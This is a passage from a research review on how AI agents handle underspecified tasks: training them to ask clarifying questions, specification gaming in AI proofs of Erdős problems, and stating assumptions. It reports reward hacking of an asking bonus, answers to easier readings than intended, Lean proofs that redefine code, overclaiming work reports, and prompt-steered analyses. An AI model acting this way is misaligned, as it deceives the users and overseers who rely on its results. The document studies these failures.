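| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI completed only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two did about as well as each other, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked nothing.

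The scores only partly explain the results. Even CLARITI's questions were answerable just 37% of the time, and the version trained only by imitation scored slightly higher on answerability but solved far fewer tasks. The full report also may not include everything its writer knows. The manager may know why she needs the space without having written it down.

### A limited number of questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to help people describe pictures for an image generator. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid 1 to 15 details from each description, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. A simulated user answered from the full description without volunteering anything. The model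 then wrote its own description and was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it included.

If the model asks about the wood of a table when the hidden details are all about the food, it uses up a question without learning any of them. Training compared the score of each of 32 attempts at the same request with their average score. Details that were easy to guess appeared in most attempts and gave none of them an advantage, so the model learned mainly from differences in what it asked.

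The researchers also trained a version with an impatient user, who might stop answering early. If the limit is B questions, the chance that this user answers at most b is (b/B)^1.5. With a limit of ten, the chance that the user answers five or fewer is 35%. The researchers expected this version to learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

They used 290 descriptions for training and 78 others for the final test.

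| Share of hidden details recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| Patient user in the test | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Impatient user in the test | – | 69.1% | 65.9% |

Without asking questions, the trained models did about as well as the untrained one, so nearly all the improvement came from asking rather than better guessing. Training with an impatient user gave no advantage, even when the test user was also impatient.

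The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice as many as before, they asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training had always set the number of questions, so the models had never practised this decision.

In a study with 76 people, each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per round from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one. The trained model's final descriptions and images also matched the photographs better, and its rounds took 440 seconds, compared with 534 for the untrained model.

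However, its questions were about 21 words longer, and the total text in a round rose from 194 to 267 words. Limiting the number of questions encourages a model to put more into each one. The participants could also look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, while the manager has no picture of the drive she wants.

### How training to ask can fail

A model rewarded for asking questions may ask about everything, ask to avoid work, or learn habits that work only with the simulated user it trained with. Some training designs protect against these failures better than others.

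| Design | Asking about everything | Asking to avoid work | Habits of a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | The direct answer wins ties. | The final answer must be right. | Different simulated users take part in training and testing. |
| CIGAsk | A question about a clear request costs 0.30. | The final answer counts, and the model can ask at most three questions. | The simulated user rejects vague questions. |
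| CLARITI | Redundant and repetitive questions lose credit. | Nothing discourages questions that the code could answer. | Training uses a judge instead of a user's replies. |
| Limited interaction | The number of questions is fixed. | The final description must contain the hidden details. | People tested the trained model. |

A fixed penalty for unnecessary questions reduces over-asking but, like a fixed confidence threshold, doesn't account for the stakes. A developer who wants an agent to ask more readily before a permanent deletion would have to vary the penalty, or the loss for a wrong result, according to how much harm a mistake could do.

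An agent avoids work when it asks the manager which files she has opened lately instead of checking the dates. CIGAsk's bonus could encourage similar behavior, because it gives 0.30 for any question about an ambiguous request, even a useless one. Li and colleagues saw this problem in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model. Without the reward for what the reply added, the model asked about as often as before, but almost all its answers after asking were wrong. CLARITI gives credit for asking about any detail in the full report, even one the coding agent could have found itself.

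Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, let a small model ask questions only after it had seen the result of an agent's latest action. In simulated customer service, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks when no questions were asked. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the completion rate fell to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 per task, and the rate rose to 17.8%. When training used a language model's ratings of the questions instead, the rate fell to 13.2%, so questions that a model rates highly may not help the agent. The differences are small, and the model asking the questions had only 1.7 billion parameters.

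Deng and colleagues also found that an overly generous simulated user undermines training. If the user reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model earns its reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore used a simulated user that gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. An unreliable user also undermines training. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a much smaller model, whose replies fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. CIGAsk then asked about just 46% of ambiguous requests.

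Strict users are unrealistic too, like the operator in the planning tasks, and a model trained only with them has rarely had to deal with information it didn't ask for. Of the four studies in the table, only the picture study tested its trained model with people. Its simulated impatient user stopped at random, but people answered fewer questions from the better questioner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and propose building this into future simulated users.

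## When a model answers an easier question than the one intended

An agent that doesn't ask about a missing detail still has to act on some reading of the task, and training can favour the reading that is easiest to carry out. Suppose the manager wants the agent to judge a file's age by when somebody last opened it, but her instruction also allows judging it by creation date. The agent can read creation dates directly, while it has to piece together last-opened dates from incomplete access logs. The automatic grader passes any attempt that frees enough space and deletes only files at least three years old by either date.

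In 1,000 training attempts, the agent uses the last-opened date 800 times, but it usually runs out of time with the logs and passes only 15% of the time. It uses the creation date the other 200 times and passes 90% of the time. The grader therefore rewards 180 attempts that used the wrong date and 120 that used the right one. Reinforcement learning then shifts the agent towards the creation date, although at first it usually chose the reading she meant.

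Answering an easier question than the one intended is specification gaming through interpretation. The answer fits the wording of the task and passes the check, but it relies on a reading the task-giver didn't intend. The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where people can verify that an answer is correct and still find that it answers the wrong question.

### What a proof checker confirms

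Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Someone must first translate the question from ordinary language into a formal statement. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but the check gives no evidence that the translation was right.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 such statements maintained by Google DeepMind, and sorts faulty ones by the source of the fault: a mistake in translation, a detail that the original question omits and readers take for granted, or an error in the original. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements. One of them, for Erdős problem 978, is about whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. If one such prime power divides every value, the answer is trivially no. Nobody would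 ask about that case, but the original question didn't exclude it, so the formal statement had to exclude it explicitly.

Faults of this kind don't usually make a problem easier. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that did not match their sources. Of these, seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

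### Problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), when Erdős had been unclear, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of the question.

Problem 728 is about factorials (5! means 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5). In outline, it asks whether there are whole numbers a, b and n that meet three conditions:

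- a and b are both larger than εn.
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!.
- a + b exceeds n by more than C log n.

The wording included "Let C > 0 and ε > 0 be sufficiently small", which left two points open.

It is unclear whether C has to be small or only ε does. When n is a million, log n is about 13.8, so a + b has to exceed n by at least 2 if C = 0.1 and by at least 139 if C = 10. A proof for small C leaves the large values open, so only a proof for every C covers both readings.

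The wording also didn't limit how large a and b could be. If a may equal n, then a! b! and n! (a + b − n)! are both n! b!, so the first divides the second for any b. Any large b then gives a solution, and the problem is trivial. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal version of the problem, notes that the website showed this simpler form. The formal version lets C take any positive value and also sets an upper limit, C′ log n, on how far a + b may exceed n. For large n, this rules out a = n, because the excess would then be b, which is larger than εn and so exceeds the limit.

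*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts how AI systems solved the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, had turned it into a Lean proof. Nobody disputed that the proof was valid, but it settled only one version of the problem, and nobody could say whether Erdős had meant that version. Participants in an online forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result and worked out which version should count as the problem.

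On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It answered yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. For any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, the theorem gives infinitely many triples in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the excess. For each prime p, it compares how many times p divides the two sides. One side depends on how many carries occur when m is added to itself in base p. A counting argument then shows that, for large M, at least one m between M and 2M has enough carries for every relevant prime. The excess k is about c log M, where c can be any positive number, so the same argument works for small and large C.

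The theorem therefore answers the question whether or not C has to be small, and it does so without using the trick. Whenever one reading implies the others, a solver can satisfy them all by aiming for the most demanding one. The shared drive task has no such reading, because deleting files by creation date and by the date they were last opened produces different lists, and neither satisfies both readings.

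Problem 728 is only weak evidence that the AI systems preferred an easy reading. Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians on the forum, wrote that Erdős had misstated the problem and that the community had reconstructed its intended form only in the preceding months. Sothanaphan doesn't record whether Barreto or the AI systems chose the first version. But the quick second proof shows that the systems were able to answer the intended question once someone told them which question it was.

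### Problem 124

Aristotle had proved a version of Erdős problem 124 a few weeks earlier, in November 2025. The formal statement contained an extra hypothesis that its writers had not intended. An extra hypothesis normally weakens a theorem, because the theorem then covers only cases where the hypothesis holds. But *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so the proof also works without it.

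The more important difference was between two questions that Erdős himself had asked. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users that Nguyễn (2025) started, Bloom explained that the original 1996 paper contained a harder version, which the AI's proof appeared not to address. Erdős asked the easier version on his own in two obscure collections of problems published in 1997. Bloom compared its difficulty to that of a competition problem.

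Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version both times and miswrote it. But he also noted that Erdős and his co-authors did not mention the easy solution in the 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant to ask the easier question.

Aristotle did not have to interpret the problem, because Boris Alexeev, who ran it, gave it a ready-made formal statement. Every difference between the statement Aristotle proved and the harder question came from choices people had made.

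### Who writes the formal statement

A system that writes both the statement and the proof can more easily change the question. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved eight problems from a long-running list in group theory, a branch of algebra. It usually wrote a correct formal statement that needed little editing, but sometimes it chose a different definition from the intended one or combined features of several definitions.

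One safeguard is to have someone other than the solver settle the problem statement in advance. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the formal version used the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only technical adaptations. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, took 50 of its statements from the same collection. For the 17 problems without an existing statement, a program wrote one, and one of the researchers checked that it matched the original problem.

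A model can also cheat more crudely, by redefining part of the surrounding code so that Lean accepts a proof of something else. For Google DeepMind's collection, separate programs check for this, and people inspect every proof of an open conjecture. Someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the original question, because those programs can't detect a valid proof that answers the wrong question.

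### The sweep of 700 problems

The largest set of cases comes from problems stated in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves the solution or the agent reaches its attempt limit.

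Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could not give 12 of these a definite grade, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows:

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

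Of the 63 valid answers, 50 (79%) did not answer the intended question, often because they relied on a reading that made it trivial. Of the other 13, nine repeated or cited existing solutions and four appeared to be new. The researchers found that checking the proofs took less work than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question.

Aletheia was much weaker in December 2025 than current systems are, so the 68.5% error rate is out of date. The proportion of valid answers to unintended questions may also have changed, though better interpretation would have little to do with it (see the arithmetic below).

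### Problem 75

In one case, a correct reading of the published wording led to the wrong question. Problem 75 concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, and in which every finite part contains a large group of points with no lines between them.

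Aletheia found a correct solution by applying a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another internal model solved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about, though people had to repair one step. Outside experts then noticed that the website's wording, though copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, was not what he had meant.

Feng and colleagues state that the stronger version should also require the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The model's graph has 2 to the power ℵ₁ points, which is more than ℵ₁, so its proof depends on Erdős having left this condition out. Nothing in the sentence would have alerted a careful reader to the omission, but comparing it with two other papers in which Erdős stated the question correctly could have exposed the mistake.

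### Missing conventions or a preference for ease

Feng and colleagues attribute a few of the misreadings to mistakes on the website or in Erdős's papers, and most to conventions that Aletheia hadn't been given. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but the agent received the problems without those explanations. "Convolution", for example, has two standard meanings, both of them ways to combine sequences of numbers, and a reader who sees only the problem has to guess which is intended. To find the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3.

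On this account, the prompt didn't state the convention, and Aletheia made an ordinary wrong guess about it. The remedy would be to include the definitions in the prompt.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by an overlapping team, says that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is "easiest to answer", even if an expert would see at once that nobody meant it. The paper compares this to specification gaming. It presents the tendency as an observation and does not count how many misreadings made the problem easier and how many made it harder.

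Both accounts can be true. Missing conventions explain why several readings were available, and a preference for ease would explain which one the model chose. But if missing conventions were the whole explanation, we would expect some wrong guesses to make a problem harder.

Experts also have reason to reject an easy reading when a problem is still open, because an easy question would probably have been solved already. Suppose the words fit an easy and a hard reading equally well, and that an easy question has a 5% chance of staying unsolved on a public list while a hard one has a 90% chance. If the problem is still open, the probability that the easy reading is the intended one is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. The real figure is probably higher, since Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

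Some users deliberately hide the fact that a problem is unsolved. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so, according to Quanta Magazine, they made the problem seem easier than it was. The researchers who worked on the Kourovka problems sometimes gave Aristotle a formulation it couldn't recognise as an open problem. This helps a model keep working, but it also makes a trivial reading look more plausible.

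### How a filter can imitate a preference

Even if a model has no preference for easy readings, they will be overrepresented among its correct answers, because it is more likely to produce a correct proof when the question is easy.

Suppose Aletheia read 600 of the 700 problems as intended and misread the other 100 as easier ones. If it solved 50 of the misread problems and 13 of the rest, it would match the sweep's actual figures of 50 valid answers to unintended questions and 13 to intended ones. The unintended share would be 79%, even though the model misread only one problem in seven. A stronger model that misread just as often, but solved all 100 of the easier problems and 30% of the rest, would give 100 unintended and 180 intended answers. The unintended share would fall to 36%, although the model interpreted questions no better.

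Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements is evidence that this filter is strong. The company regularly runs AlphaProof and other automated provers on the statements. These programs receive a finished statement, so they can't pick a convenient reading. Yet *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the proofs and disproofs mainly find mistranslated statements.

Repeated attempts make the filter stronger. Suppose an agent tries the easy reading in 10% of its rounds and succeeds in half of those, and in the other rounds tries the intended reading and succeeds 2% of the time. After one round, the agent has a valid answer to the easy reading for 5% of problems. If it continues until it finds a proof, for up to ten independent rounds, this rises to 37%. An agent that checks and revises its own work, as Aletheia does, can therefore end up answering an easy reading more often than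 it would choose one at the start.

If developers then train a model on the answers that passed, the model can develop a real preference for the kind of answer the filter let through, as the agent with the access logs did. Experiments outside mathematics show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn a score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The small model trained by Li and colleagues earned its bonus for asking questions but didn't use the replies. It was gaming a reward for asking, not choosing the easier of two readings, so the result makes the second account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

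### A test that varies ease

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping a task's wording fixed and changing which reading is easier. For a problem about convolution, researchers could give the model a small library of theorems, with a result that almost settles the additive reading in one version and the Dirichlet reading in the other. The model should choose the same reading both times if it goes by what it treats as the word's usual meaning, but switch if it tends to choose the easier reading.

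The researchers would have to record which reading the model chose in every attempt, including failed ones. The next table compares two hypothetical models that each solve the easier reading 50% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time.

| Share using the additive reading | Additive is easier | Dirichlet is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a preference for ease, all attempts | 70% | 70% |
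| The same model, correct answers only | 96% | 19% |
| Model with a preference for ease, all attempts | 90% | 30% |
| The same model, correct answers only | 99% | 4% |

If researchers look only at correct answers, both models appear to switch to whichever interpretation is easier. They need the full set of attempts to see that the first model never changed its interpretation. When an agent revises its work, researchers should also record its interpretation before the first check, since later rounds may change it.

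The change in difficulty must not give the model evidence of what the task-giver meant. If the shared drive shows when each file was created but hides when it was last opened, an agent might reasonably infer that the manager thinks in terms of creation dates. It would be better to vary something she doesn't know about, such as how quickly the agent's tool can search the access logs. The researchers should also test each reading separately with complete instructions, to confirm that the supposedly easier one is easier for the model.

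Two additions would help identify the cause. Stating the missing convention in half of the attempts would show how many misreadings come from a lack of information. If the prompt says that "convolution" means Dirichlet convolution and the model still answers the additive question when that is easier, a missing definition can't be the reason. The researchers could also train two copies of a model, one with a grader that accepts any valid reading and the other with a grader that accepts only the intended one. If only the first copy starts to favor easier readings, its grader is the cause.

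Neither of the papers by Feng and colleagues reports such a test, and the other work on the Erdős problems described here doesn't vary difficulty while keeping the wording fixed. A simpler step would be to rerun the 50 misread problems, except those whose published wording was wrong, with Bloom's conventions in the prompt. If most of the misreadings disappeared, missing conventions would explain most of the sweep's result. If they remained, the case for a preference for easier questions would be stronger, and developers would have more reason to make models state the interpretation they used.

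## Stating the interpretation that was used

A mathematician who reads "I took convolution to mean additive convolution" above a proof can tell at once whether the proof answers her question, instead of having to work that out from the proof itself. A similar statement would let the manager catch a wrong guess about her files without checking thousands of them.

### What to say

Suppose the agent on the shared drive knows that tonight's backup needs 200 gigabytes. It has moved some files to the recycle bin and now reports to the manager. A useful statement might read:

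> I took "old files" to mean files that nobody has opened for three years. A five-year cut-off would have covered only 90 GB, and tonight's backup needs 200 GB. I moved the 11,400 matching files (240 GB) to the recycle bin, where they still take up space. Counting age from creation instead would add another 1,900 files, including the budget template you open every Monday. If you reply "restore", I'll put everything back. If you reply "empty", I'll erase the files before the backup starts at midnight.

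It has six parts:

- The open phrase, "old files", shows her which of her words the agent had to interpret.
- The value, three years since last opening, is exact enough to check.
- The reason lets her correct a mistaken fact. If the backup needs only 80 GB, the five-year cut-off will do.
- The main alternative, counting from creation, is the reading she is most likely to have meant instead.
- The change in the result tells her whether the difference matters to her.
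- The way back tells her what to do if the guess was wrong.

A bad statement would be: "I removed old and unnecessary files based on reasonable assumptions and freed 240 GB. Let me know if you'd like any changes!" It doesn't define "old", and she can't object to assumptions that the agent hasn't named. The claim about freed space is also false, because the files in the bin still take up space. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where agents do some real work and then claim a broader outcome for it. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, gives the example of a summary that says a product meets all the user's requirements when the agent never applied the right filters. To avoid this, the software around the model could copy the cut-off and the number of files from the command that ran.

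### Where to put it

| Form | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A line before the work starts | The manager can correct the reading before it does any harm. | She has to be there, and the agent may not know yet how much the choice matters. |
| A note in the final report | The agent can give exact consequences. | She may read it too late or not at all. |
| A named setting, such as "age counted from: last opening" | She can change the value and run the task again. | She may take it for a fixed part of the system. |
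| Results under several readings | She can compare results without having a rule in mind. | The work costs more, and she can compare only a few versions. |

In a short reply, one clause is enough to state the interpretation, as in "Counting from the date each was last opened, 11,400 files are more than three years old." The user sees it within seconds and can respond.

In a long autonomous task, the agent should state its interpretation in a line at the start and add a note at the end, because some choices come up only during the work. It can't say that 1,900 files depend on the starting date until it has listed the files, so it should do that before writing the opening line. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, building a planning mode for a spreadsheet agent. In this mode, the agent can read the workbook but not edit it. It asks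 questions, then presents a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit or carry out in part. If the user skips a question, the agent doesn't repeat it, but makes an assumption where necessary and shows it in the plan. In a study with 24 people, the planning mode reduced the need for later refinement, though the finished workbooks were about as good as those made without it.

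Showing several results works well when the user would find it hard to choose without seeing them. A participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted the agent to compare the options automatically, because users may not know which options exist. Another preferred a display that showed what the agent could not find.

An automated pipeline, such as a nightly clean-up, may have no reader. In that case, the interpretation should be recorded in a named setting and stored with the output. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) does something similar for computer code by having the model list its assumptions along with the program, as records that the programmer can revise.

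A setting should also show who chose its value. Leth (2026), in *The model won't question your premise*, describes building an app to find the foods behind a person's symptoms. He tested it on invented food diaries, in which the harmful food made the person ill about half the times they ate it. The model had picked that figure without noting it down, and later sessions treated it as given. After six rounds of tuning, Leth tried the milder effect that his real users would have, and the app, which had seemed dependable, now seemed nearly useless. A label such as "50%, chosen by the model" might have made him question the figure in the first round.

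Some agents also have nowhere to write an explanation. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested what models do when their stored memory conflicts with a written procedure. In 887 runs, the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of these (98.8%) it produced no text besides the call. The models were GPT-OSS and two from the older Llama family, so the figure may not hold for current ones. With any model, though, developers can prevent the problem by building a deletion tool that won't run until the agent has filled in the cut-off, the starting date, the main alternative and the number of files that depend on it. A program can then stop the job and alert someone if that number is above, say, 1,000, since otherwise nobody may read the record until they notice a file is missing.

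### Research agents that stated assumptions

Wen and colleagues measured how often research agents state their assumptions and how good the resulting answers are. The three junior researchers mentioned earlier used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded any question whose answer had missed the point. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version of the question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these first versions, 45% lacked a detail of scope, 37% an exact technical term and 33% a preference about the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

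A language model then introduced the same kinds of gaps into nearly 900 complete questions from three existing tests. It deleted preferences and limits of time, place or population, and replaced exact terms with general ones ("non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers"). Another version of each question combined all the changes that applied. Two of the researchers checked the results and corrected some. When GPT-4o had to tell the rewritten questions from people's own first attempts, it was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only a little better than guessing.

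Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, which are fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer by how well it met the needs in the complete question. The table shows average scores out of 100. For questions with all the changes, it also shows the share of runs in which the agent asked for clarification (Ask), stated an assumption (Assume) or showed no sign of noticing a gap (Unaware).

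| Agent | Test | Score, complete question | Score, all changes | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 47.7 | 30.8 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 45.7 | 25.8 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | ScholarQA-Bench | 52.4 | 37.7 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
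| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 39.1 | 21.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 43.8 | 20.7 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 43.1 | 25.9 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

In most runs, the agents showed no awareness that details were missing, although DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half its runs on DeepResearch Bench. When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked for clarification in more than 9.5% of its runs on any test. Missing scope and terminology generally lowered scores more than missing preferences did.

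For the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly. One question was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. A reader who checked the references could have found that they supported the claims, even though the answer addressed a different question.

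Wen and colleagues also compared how much quality the Assume and Unaware runs lost relative to the complete question. They altered the question's scope, terminology, preferences or everything, and the Assume runs lost more in three of these four conditions. The researchers suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps, which they can fill with a plausible guess, and notice the ones that leave them really uncertain. The result therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

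Suppose 80 questions have a small gap that lowers the score by 10 points, and 20 have a serious gap that lowers it by 40, whether or not the agent states its assumption. If the agent notices 4 of the small gaps and 16 of the serious ones, its Assume runs lose an average of (4 × 10 + 16 × 40) / 20 = 34 points, and its Unaware runs lose an average of (76 × 10 + 4 × 40) / 80 = 11.5. The Assume runs lose about three times as many points, even though stating the assumption had no effect on the score.

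The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it, because nobody replied to the agents in this experiment. Some assumptions might never have reached a user anyway, because the sorting was based on the agent's recorded reasoning as well as its final answer. A fair test would give the agent the same question and the same interpretation, with and without a stated assumption, then let the user respond. The experiment does show that stating an assumption doesn't by itself correct a bad guess.

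### Many agents, one set of data

In data analysis, researchers can measure how much one interpretive choice can matter by giving hundreds of agents the same data and question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents study ten years of trading in a large American investment fund. One question was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both results can be true because the share price rose.

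The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25. A reader who knows which measure an agent used therefore knows the main reason another agent might get a different answer. But running one model repeatedly may not reveal the other measure. Gao and Xiao tried 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 counted shares. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis with models from at least two providers.

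Gao and Xiao then used agents to re-examine ten published papers by human researchers. One agent listed the choices behind each paper, another rejected indefensible options, and a third ran the analysis under many combinations of the rest, 1,755 in all. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that defined the outcome as the paper did and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The choices that could do most to overturn the conclusions were mostly missing from the papers. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the results don't show how common this is. The checks cost between $28 and $96 per paper, so it is affordable to produce results under several interpretations when the work matters.

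Instructions to document every choice help only partly. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave such instructions to agents in 4,946 runs on three datasets, and 3,303 runs passed a check of their methods. Even in the runs that passed, agents disagreed about whether a hypothesis was supported. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) later compared the code and reports from about 200 of the runs, along with work by human teams on the same question. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the reports. From the text alone, their method recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. These figures are uncertain, since switching the model that read the reports roughly doubled the share of unmentioned decisions in one comparison.

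A report can also leave out how the user framed the task. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the prompt that pushed hardest for support than under a sceptical one. Just calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference. The most extreme prompt also told agents not to mention the nature of the exercise in their reports. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with results under several specifications.

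A full account of the chosen analysis can still leave out how the agent chose it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents to believe that immigration increases support for the welfare state and others to believe that it reduces support. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. Across this and three similar questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods. The reviewers had a summary of each reported analysis, including its sample and measures, but the summaries didn't include the results of the agent's other 99 models.

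*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question. Most of their estimates stayed close to those of human teams, and telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration view didn't shift the estimates overall. The agents reported many estimates per run, an average of 53 for Claude Code, so they had less opportunity to pick a convenient one. But when the prompt asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 10% to 90% while its estimates hardly changed. It had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. That rule is also an interpretive choice, so agents should disclose it.

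### Objections to relying on disclosure

People may not read a long list of assumptions. In 180 pieces of AI-written code, *AssumptionMiner* found two to five unreported assumptions per task, few enough for a short note, but the analyses that Balaji and colleagues examined contained about 18 decisions each. An agent can put the choices that most affect the result first and leave the rest in a file. One line would be enough for Gao and Xiao's question about trading volume, but for another of their questions the most important choice explained only 14% of the variation, so one line would leave out most of what mattered. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users faced long logs in which everything looked equally important, and it recommends collapsing the routine steps.

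People examine assumptions when the software makes them stop. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI-generated plan and draft. Some had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions before reviewing the draft. This reduced overreliance on the AI more than "what if" questions about changing a step in the plan, and it didn't add to the mental effort. Participants still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so user ratings may be a poor guide to which form of disclosure works.

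Programmers in *Waypoint* (2026) also corrected plans, asking for 42 rounds of revision in 32 sessions of reviewing coding agents' plans. But these were people in a study, and they saw the plans before the work began. Neither experiment measured how often a busy manager reads a note at the end of a finished job. A developer would have to measure that rate for each product instead of using the 70% assumed earlier.

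Another objection is that stating an interpretation can excuse a bad guess. An agent could delete everything older than a month, report the cut-off and appear transparent. There is some evidence that agents state assumptions when they should ask. When all the changes had been made to the question, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR asked in at most 2% of their runs on any test but stated an assumption in 6% to 51%. The answer is to judge the choice and the statement separately, so that a clear report does not excuse skipping a necessary question. How to score the two is a matter for training.

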